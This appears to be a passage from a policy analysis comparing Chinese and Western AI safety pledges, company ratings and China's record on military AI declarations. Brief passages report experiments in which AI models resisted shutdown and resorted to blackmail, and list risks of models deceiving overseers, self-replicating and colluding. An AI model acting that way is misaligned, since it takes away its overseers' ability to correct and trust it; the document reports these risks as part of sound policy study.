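Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined Zhipu on the Seoul list on 7 February 2025, when the British government added them and the American firms Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. MiniMax makes language models and character chatbots, and 01.AI is an open-source developer founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee. Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, which began three days later, so MiniMax and 01.AI had almost no time to meet the deadline.

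All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list had already signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024. The English copy in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists the first signatories by their registered names, and under their usual names they are:

- the language-model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the large technology groups Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, with ByteDance signing through its cloud business, Volcano Engine;
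- the AI specialists Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii and SenseTime;
- the internet security firm 360;
- China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They were the phone and telecoms equipment makers Honor, Vivo and ZTE, and the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Moonshot, whose reasoning model Singer compared with OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, had signed neither text.

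Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he doesn't think the companies stayed away for lack of interest. But if the organisers invited several and only Zhipu signed, the others chose not to, and that choice can be more informative than a signature. They may have disliked the promise to stop, or been wary of joining a list kept by a foreign government without a signal from their own government.

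### What each text requires

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul text's procedure in full. A company assesses the severe risks of each frontier model, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and describes how it will keep the risks below them. If it can't keep them below the thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

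The threshold promise could cost a developer more than any other promise in either text. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, and no safeguard reliably prevents it, the company has to shelve the model and lose what it spent on training.

The Seoul signatories also kept a good deal of discretion. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It can keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and it can change its approach if it publicly explains why.

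The Chinese signatories promised to "define realistic safety risk baselines", the closest they came to setting a threshold. They did not say what they would do if a model fell short of a baseline.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese AI Safety Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier AI only | AI models in general, with extra testing for large ones |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | By insiders and outsiders, for severe and novel threats | By dedicated experts before each release or update |
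| Risk thresholds | Set by each company, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines |
| Promise not to develop or deploy | Yes, if the company cannot keep risks below its thresholds | None |
| Transparency | A published safety framework by February 2025 | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities and limits, with no date |
| Data security | No specific promise on training or user data | Detect poisoned training data; encrypt and restrict access to user and business data |
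| Other security | Protect unreleased models from hackers and insiders | Test infrastructure for weaknesses and plan for incidents |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The red-teaming promises differ more than they appear to. The Chinese signatories agreed to focus their tests of large models on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Companies sell AI in these fields, so the tests would mostly catch problems such as bad medical advice. Weapons and loss of control are not on the list. The signatories did promise to research "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but a promise to research a risk is weaker than a promise to run a test that a model has to pass.

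The Chinese text is stronger on data, where its signatories made promises that the Seoul signatories did not. Unlike the Seoul text, it also covers open-source models, which matter more to Chinese companies than to most of their American rivals. At least seven Chinese developers make highly capable systems and release the weights, the files that allow anyone to run and alter a model, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a risk assessment by the Center for a New American Security. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so safeguards have to be in place before release. "Appropriate" safety measures could mean careful testing for dangerous abilities or a warning in the licence.

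Singer suggests that China left out thresholds because its government wants AI to boost the economy and was still trying to reassure technology companies after a regulatory crackdown on them. A simpler possible explanation is that the members vary widely. A promise to halt frontier AI development would mean little to China Mobile or Megvii, and a text for a whole industry tends to contain what all its members can accept.

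### The ministry behind the Chinese text

CAICT says in its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, that it drafted the Chinese commitments and issued them through AIIA. The industry ministry oversees CAICT and guides AIIA. CAICT also provides AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general. The pledge is voluntary, but it carries some weight because a company that ignored it would be ignoring people with close ties to one of its regulators.

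A pledge may also become law. Singer says that AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and produced an earlier self-discipline pledge. He says this work became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happens again, the companies that signed in December 2024 will have accepted an early version of their later legal duties, which is a bigger commitment than the text suggests.

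A more recent sign of this comes from CAICT, which says in its report that it is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk. The standard would set requirements for how companies organise their safety work, run their procedures and control risks. These requirements closely match the first of the six commitments. But a standard is not a regulation, and the main author of China's AI rules is the Cyberspace Administration, not the industry ministry. Singer's earlier case is also a single sequence of events, and the same officials might have produced the same regulations without any pledge.

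### Whether "safety" means the same thing

Singer thinks the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese text directly, because the two are similar and sometimes identically worded. He describes "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and the Communist Party's language, disputed this in July 2025. The Chinese word in the pledge's title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and in official use it covers the security of the Party's rule. Colville compared the pledge with a national standard for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. The standard requires companies to test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, and to update the bank monthly. Violations of "core socialist values", such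 as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list of risks. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories had contributed to the standard.

He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied with statements about the government's work for ethnic minorities and did not name a programme. Alibaba's model named some programmes and also promoted official ones.

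Colville is right about the word *anquan*, and the translations support him. When CAICT published a revised version of the commitments in July 2025, the English title referred to "security and safety", while the Chinese title still used the single word *anquan*. The English text, as reposted in Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), also describes self-discipline as a foundation for "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese text refers to the trust of society. CAICT seems to have adjusted the English for foreign readers.

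His evidence is weaker support for the claim that the companies had political content in mind when they signed. The December pledge does not mention such content, and the law requires them to filter it whatever they promise. The chatbot answers show that the filters work, but a company that censors its model can also test whether the model helps people make weapons.

CAICT uses both meanings in its own writing. It runs a safety benchmark for language models with more than 30 organisations, which tests content, data security and ethics. In a report, CAICT says the tests help companies stay within the "red lines" of compliance, whereas in the Shanghai and Seoul discussions of frontier AI, a red line is a dangerous ability that a model must not have. But in the same report, CAICT also discusses experiments in which OpenAI's models resisted being shut down and Anthropic's resorted to blackmail,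 and warns that developers may lose control of their systems.

CAICT's report cites Alibaba's rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property as an example of how a company should set basic limits. For limits on frontier risks, it cites OpenAI. Its advice on detecting deception in models also relies on American and British work. If a Chinese company had published a detailed policy on such risks, CAICT would have had every reason to cite it. CAICT also summarises the Seoul Commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, and leaves out the thresholds and the promise to stop.

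Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around Shanghai's annual AI conference, also fits this reading. It found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators concentrate on content. Singer is largely right that Chinese experts and officials increasingly discuss the same risks as their Western counterparts, but Colville's account of what companies test is more accurate.

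This also affects how much the pledge added, because a signatory could meet much of its red-teaming promise with the content tests that the national standard already calls for. CSET, a Washington research centre, doubts that the standard's stricter parts are enforceable in its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan, as summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, says that China's rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and depend mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting to the government. A voluntary promise could therefore have added most on severe risks, where the Chinese commitments are vaguest.

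### Did the Chinese signatories keep the Seoul promises?

Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy".

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rates Zhipu more favourably. The Institute is an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI and regularly rates developers. In November 2025 it reported that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. It gave OpenAI the same rating.

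The two accounts may be compatible. Publishing a framework is only one of the Seoul promises, and a company still implementing its framework has not fulfilled the rest. Or Zhipu may have published its framework after the article appeared. The article looks back on the Shanghai conference of July 2025, so Zhipu would then have missed the February deadline by at least five months.

The Institute did not rate MiniMax or 01.AI, so the article's negative verdict is the main evidence on them. Neither company gained much by signing, because few people outside the field noticed, and neither faced visible consequences for failing to deliver. One would expect this result when signing requires little of a company.

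CAICT counted 20 signatories to the Seoul text in September 2025, the same number as after the British update in February. Apparently no more Chinese companies had signed, although Singer had hoped they would.

### The disclosures of July 2025

According to the same article, DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent from the second round" of Chinese commitments. That round was the revised version that CAICT presented in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 as the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. A reader objected that the framework was only a plan for later work, that companies had not yet had a chance to sign it, and that DeepSeek and others had just published disclosures on how they were carrying out the first pledge.

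CAICT's announcement of the Framework, which Secrss reposted, names no companies as signatories. It says that members of CnAISDA, the network that presents itself as China's AI safety institute, launched the Framework, and that CAICT would work with the signatory companies on disclosure and testing. The following January, CAICT was still counting signatures to the original pledge. If there was no new list for companies to join, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it was reluctant to sign.

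However, the document is more than a "work plan", because it contains seven commitments in the same style as the original six. Concordia AI found the first five unchanged. The sixth now includes assessing how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and preventing its misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which the text does not define. It no longer mentions agents or robots. The seventh covers international cooperation and public education. The revision is slightly closer to the Seoul text on severe risks, but it adds no thresholds and no promise to stop.

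The companies' disclosures do not settle whether they kept their promises. CAICT says that 18 of the 22 signatories at the time took part, so four did not. There were originally 17 signatories, so at least one of the 18 must have joined later. CAICT's report does not name the 18, so it is unclear from the report whether DeepSeek was one of them.

The result was a website listing 43 practices in areas such as safety team structure, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans. Concordia AI, which is generally sympathetic to Chinese safety work, judged them "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into what individual companies did. Readers can learn from the site that Chinese companies have red teams, but not whether a particular company tested if a particular model could help with biological weapons, what the test showed, or whether the company changed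 its release plans.

CAICT had hoped for much more than a summary of common practices. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked companies for information early in 2025, it cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as models and encouraged the companies to share how they evaluated risks.

Nobody appears to have verified the disclosures either. CAICT writes that the industry could in future use sandbox tests and outside partners to check that disclosures are true and that the measures work. CAICT would also be poorly placed to verify them itself, because it wrote the pledge and wants it to succeed, and its report thanks Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile for their help.

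Even so, 18 companies reported something within about seven months of the pledge, though they had no legal duty to do so. The pledge has no date or enforcement clause, so this is more follow-up than one would expect if the companies had signed purely for show.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It is the Chinese document that most resembles what the Seoul signatories promised, but Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed laboratory, not a company.

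Under the framework, a developer first identifies the severe risks its model could pose. These include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. For each risk, the developer sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line that the model must not cross. It then tests the model, compares the results with these lines, applies safeguards where needed, and assigns people to oversee the process.

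The laboratory also tested the method on 18 leading Chinese and foreign models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). A model below the yellow line is suitable for ordinary release with monitoring. If a model is between the yellow and red lines, the developer should add safeguards and control who can use it. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development or release, which is close to the promise missing from the Chinese pledge.

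No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers couldn't rule out the same for biological and chemical risks. Setting the lines is partly a matter of judgement, so another team could reach different conclusions from the same tests.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest note that the laboratory used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software, and that Chinese researchers had previously done little work on some of these risks. They still consider Chinese work in the field much less mature than American and British work. Concordia AI helped write the framework, so the praise for it in Concordia's newsletter isn't independent.

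The framework shows that Chinese researchers can write and apply thresholds similar to those in the Seoul text, but it does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. Shanghai AI Lab signed neither set of commitments. If a large Chinese developer adopted the framework and published its own results, that would be stronger evidence than the 43 practices.

### Ratings and measures in 2026

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their risk assessments, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and other matters. The Independent reported that Chinese companies received the lowest grades in December 2025, with Alibaba just behind DeepSeek. Zhipu did better and came fifth of eight, ahead of Meta. The gap between the top three companies and the rest was widest in risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, according to the institute's *AI Safety Index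 Winter 2025* (2025).

Results were more mixed by July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three of nine companies: xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Zhipu again came fifth. Alibaba rose to sixth, above xAI and Mistral, although those two had signed the Seoul Commitments and Alibaba had not.

These grades depend heavily on what companies publish, because the panel grades the evidence available to outsiders. A Chinese company that tested its models carefully but reported only to its government would score poorly, while a company with a carefully written framework could score well even if its engineers ignored it. Evidence available to outsiders is also what matters for judging a public commitment.

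Chinese companies took some safety measures in 2026, mostly under pressure from the state. The Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, according to a summary of its notice by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The regulator also praised several companies for their measures.

| Company | Seoul Commitments | Chinese commitments | Safety framework or rating | Measures listed by the regulator in 2026 |
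|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | Signed | Framework published, implementation in progress in November 2025; fifth of nine in July 2026 | A model that screens several kinds of content |
| MiniMax | Signed February 2025 | Signed | Seoul promises unfulfilled in 2025, according to AI Frontiers; not rated | Blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software |
| 01.AI | Signed February 2025 | Signed | Seoul promises unfulfilled in 2025, according to AI Frontiers; not rated | None listed |
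| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed | Sixth of nine in July 2026 | Digital fingerprint matching and keyword blocking |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | Failing grade, eighth of nine in July 2026 | Detection of anomalies in training data |
| Huawei | Not signed | Signed | Not rated | Checks on AI apps in its app store |
| Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent | Not signed | Signed | Not rated | None listed |

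Two of these measures overlap with the pledges. DeepSeek's data checks match the promise in the Chinese commitments to detect poisoned training data, and MiniMax's blocking of malware addresses a misuse both texts would cover. But the regulator was enforcing its own rules, so the measures can't be credited to the pledges. They suggest a Chinese company is more likely to act, and to disclose it, when a regulator requires it to act.

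Evidence on the models themselves is also mixed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely to happen soon. In its own monitoring for the first quarter of 2026, summarised in *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

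### How the Western signatories compare

The fairest way to compare companies from both sides is to check whether each one published a framework, carried it out and kept its promise to stop.

The American companies did clearly better at publishing frameworks. By November 2025, all five that the Future of Life Institute rated (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had done so, compared with one of the three Chinese signatories.

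The difference in implementation is smaller, and the evidence is weaker. The Institute recorded that Anthropic and xAI had substantially implemented their frameworks, but it relied on the companies' survey answers. OpenAI, like Zhipu, was still implementing its framework, and it was unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

The American companies' record is weakest on their most important promise, which was to pause development if their systems reached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to do this, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, so a company that openly rewrote its framework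 may not have broken the agreement's terms. But it would still have withdrawn much of what made the Seoul text more demanding than the Chinese one.

Most Chinese companies never made that promise, so they could not retreat from it. Counting broken promises would therefore favour them. Downs and colleagues warned of the same mistake in judging treaties by compliance alone. American developers promised and published more, then withdrew part of it. Outsiders could see the change because the frameworks were public, whereas a company that discloses only general practices could relax its internal limits without outsiders noticing.

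The Seoul text alone does not explain the difference between American and Chinese companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they would have met part of the commitment without signing anything. Zhipu had no such framework, so the same promise required more new work. Neither pledge covers the later models of Xiaomi, Moonshot and other non-signatories.

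The grades of July 2026 also show that a company's own account of its compliance can prove little. Anthropic came first with only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI failed, eight months after reporting that it had substantially implemented its framework. If the Institute had relied on surveys alone, xAI would have looked as compliant as Anthropic. The unverified disclosures of the 18 Chinese companies deserve the same caution.

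## What China declined to sign, and how the United States compares

China did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024, a US-led declaration on military AI, or the final documents of two military AI summits, held in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. None of the four created a legal duty, so these refusals are evidence against the charge that China joins any text it can ignore. They are still consistent with the narrower charge that China joins only texts with little substance.

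Governments decline to sign AI declarations for different reasons, so a refusal does not by itself show that a government wants fewer limits. Britain declined the Paris statement in February 2025, saying that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The United States also declined, at a summit where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation of AI. China's refusals are therefore hard to interpret without comparing the texts and looking at the reasons China gave.

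### The Seoul ministerial statement

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) opens with the names of 27 countries and the European Union. The list includes 25 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. China, Brazil and Ireland are missing, though Ireland was at least indirectly present through the European Union. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined, so the group was not limited to American allies.

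The ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley. They said a model could pose severe risks if it could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They recognised an "increasing role" for governments in promoting outside evaluations of risky frontier models developed in their countries. They also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described them as having "committed" to shared thresholds, which slightly overstates what they planned and hoped to do.

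A promise about frontier models developed at home places no burden on Chile or Rwanda, because neither country develops any. China has several frontier developers whose models outside evaluators might have wanted to test. The United States was in the same position and still endorsed the statement, but it had already decided to set up an AI safety institute to do this kind of testing.

The list of names does not show whether China rejected the text or never had the chance to join it. China's absence from the leaders' Seoul Declaration (UK government, 2024), issued a day earlier, is even less informative, because that declaration came from a small meeting of ten countries and the European Union, all of them G7 members or close partners of the United States.

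### Three summits on military AI

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, are separate from the series that began at Bletchley. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, and governments there agreed on a "call to action".

News reports conflict on whether China joined the 2023 text on military AI. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in February 2026, says China did not join the agreements at either earlier summit. But Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported for Reuters from The Hague that China had signed. Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, also listed China as a supporter of the 2023 text.

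The official list, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), settles the matter, since its 57 names include China, the United States and Britain. The 2026 story calls the outcome of both summits a "blueprint for action", but only the Seoul document had that name, so the writer probably merged the two texts.

China did not support the Seoul blueprint. Sixty-one states did, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) reports that China sent a delegation and attended the ministerial dialogue on the final day, so it had the chance to join. About thirty of the governments present made the same choice. They included India and Israel, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China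 Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

Support fell at the A Coruña summit, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the "Pathways to Action". The list of endorsers in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later grew to 45, including Britain but not China or the United States. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, doubts whether there will be a fourth summit.

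Like China, many countries that endorsed the first text did not endorse the third. Of the 57 names on the Dutch list, 24 are missing from the Spanish one, including Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. China stopped endorsing the texts one summit earlier than the United States.

China also did not join the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of ten measures that the United States drafted. Forty-five countries joined it in November 2023. Analysts told the journalist Amber Wang that China was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options.

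### How the accepted text differs from the refused ones

Governments made few promises in the call to action from REAIM (2023). Seven of its 25 points begin with "We recognise", including one acknowledging that nobody can fully foresee the effects of military AI. The blueprint from REAIM (2024) has principles on human control, and the Pathways from REAIM (2026) contain recommendations that a defence ministry could turn into a checklist.

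| Subject | The Hague, 2023 (China endorsed) | Seoul, 2024 (China declined) | A Coruña, 2026 (China declined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | Work to ensure that humans remain responsible for decisions | Keep appropriate human involvement, including control over the use of force | AI should support human judgement without replacing it; clear chains of command |
| Testing | A warning about adopting AI without enough testing | More discussion of "rigorous" testing | Test systems for defined uses, and certify them where appropriate |
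| Legal reviews of weapons | Not mentioned | Encourage effective procedures | Conduct them |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control over all actions critical to a decision to use them | Not mentioned |
| Records | Not mentioned | Improve traceability | Keep audit trails and report incidents |
| Openness to other states | Exchange good practices | Exchange information and build confidence | Share review methods and consider visits to facilities, if national security allows |

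Specific wording seems to have put off other governments besides China's. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without a legal commitment. Other delegates blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants restrictions but fears accepting them alone.

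The recommendation on legal reviews would have added little to China's existing duties, because China is a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that already requires states to review the legality of new weapons. China's military publishes little about its weapons, so it would probably have been less receptive to the recommendations on sharing information, though even these let each government decide what its national security allows it to share.

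### The reasons China gave

After the Seoul summit, China stated its principles but did not explain why it had declined to sign the blueprint. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China had attended "upon invitation" and listed what its delegation stood for, including prudence, a people-centred approach and multilateralism (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She also pointed to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, but nothing she cited conflicts with the blueprint.

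Ma Shengkun, who led the delegation, asked the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and avoid an arms race, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). He also encouraged all countries to assess risks, train personnel and manage AI systems according to their level of risk. Most of these points would have fitted into the blueprint too. According to the same article, foreign media had "hyped" China's decision.

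Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang, spoke about "human-centered military artificial intelligence". The other governments there also wanted human judgement to come first, so this phrase doesn't explain why China declined either.

Multilateralism is the most promising explanation among the stated principles, because Chinese diplomats often use the word to mean the UN, but a preference for the UN can't be the whole reason China declined to sign. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* reports that in The Hague, China had already recommended working through the UN. China endorsed the call to action there anyway.

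Analysts have offered other reasons. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, told Fox News (2024) that China is wary of any international agreement it did not help design. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada says some observers suspect that China wanted nothing to slow its military use of AI. This is plausible, but the blueprint would have done little to slow that use, because its supporters agreed that work on responsible use should not hamper research, development or innovation.

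Two passages in the blueprint may have bothered Chinese diplomats more. One calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep military AI from "irresponsible actors", which resembles the American argument for restricting exports to China. The other acknowledges the US-led declaration that China had declined to join. The call to action contains neither passage. This is a guess from the wording, since China has not cited either passage as a reason.

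### Human control of nuclear weapons

Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) and GZERO Media (2024) both presented China's decision in Seoul as being about nuclear weapons. This is misleading because the nuclear clause is part of one of twenty points.

Two months later China accepted the basic idea. Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

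The Lima wording is narrower than the Seoul blueprint's because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The blueprint called for human control and involvement for all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision, which could cover software that analyses warnings of an incoming attack. This clause also repeated, almost word for word, a pledge that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022, and China may not have wanted to adopt a formula that three other nuclear powers had written.

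China probably gave up very little by agreeing to the Lima statement. No leader is likely to want software to decide on nuclear war, and outsiders have no way to verify that humans make that decision. The statement still has some value because other governments can hold China and the United States to it publicly. It also shows that China was not rejecting human control in principle when it declined to sign in Seoul.

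The same caution applies to Western governments. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, though they had made much the same promise in 2022. China did not vote against it but may have abstained; the UN's summary does not name the countries that did.

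### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The next agreements came almost two years later, under President Donald Trump. In September 2026 the White House announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Without a definition, either government could stay silent about an accident and claim to have kept the agreement.

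The American side was at least as careful as China to avoid further obligations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). An incident channel could still be useful in a crisis if officials used it, because each government would want to know whether the other had ordered an attack or lost control of a system.

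Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. According to VOA, neither government included the agreement in any written statement after the talks.

Bessent's words, as quoted by Rediff (2026), leave the scope of the agreement unclear. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Warships already use automatic guns against incoming missiles, and these guns fire too fast for a person to approve each burst. The agreement would rule them out under the first statement but not under the second.

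China's version was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", which nearly repeats a line from his 2023 Initiative and does not mention weapons. Xinhua would probably have mentioned a new promise about China's armed forces, so the understanding is weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. It would lose some of that speed if a clear limit on military autonomy required it to involve a person in every important decision.

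### Autonomous weapons at the UN

In November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Under it, the Secretary-General would collect governments' views and write a report, so supporting it committed governments to very little. The vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. China abstained, as did Israel, Iran and Turkey. The United States and Britain voted for the resolution, while Russia and India voted against it.

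China nevertheless says it supports a ban on some of these weapons. In 2018 it told UN talks in Geneva that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its position paper described such weapons as having no human involvement once started, being impossible to stop, being unable to distinguish between targets, and learning in ways that exceeded their makers' expectations. Few armies would want a weapon that fits this description. In 2022 China proposed separating "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones and prohibiting only the former.

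This is the part of China's AI diplomacy that best fits its critics' description. China supports a binding ban, but on terms that would exclude most weapons its armed forces might build. The ban would be shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use for treaties.

In Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other governments tried to go further, proposing negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The parties to the convention on inhumane conventional weapons agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The talks ended on 21 November, two days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

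The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments, but not China. That omission does not establish that China was more willing to accept them. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal, and a government that disliked it could have stayed quiet while Russia and the United States objected.

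China has been more cooperative on military AI in general. In July 2024, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, broadly supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject, and the Assembly passed one in late 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, which is consistent with what Fu said. The Assembly decided only to hold informal discussions in Geneva, so supporting the resolution committed China to little.

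### China, the United States and Britain on the same texts

The table lists "stayed out" where a government is missing from the endorsers, whether or not it openly refused.

| Text | Led or hosted by | Military use | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, February 2023 | Netherlands and South Korea | Yes | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Britain | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |
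| Political declaration on military AI, November 2023 | United States | Yes | Stayed out | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/265, March 2024 | United States | No | Co-sponsored | Led | Joined the consensus |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | No | Stayed out | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 78/311, July 2024 | China | No | Led | Co-sponsored | Joined the consensus |
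| Seoul military blueprint, September 2024 | South Korea, with Britain and three others | Yes | Stayed out | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | France | No | Endorsed | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| A Coruña pathways, February 2026 | Spain | Yes | Stayed out | Stayed out | Endorsed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | India | No | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

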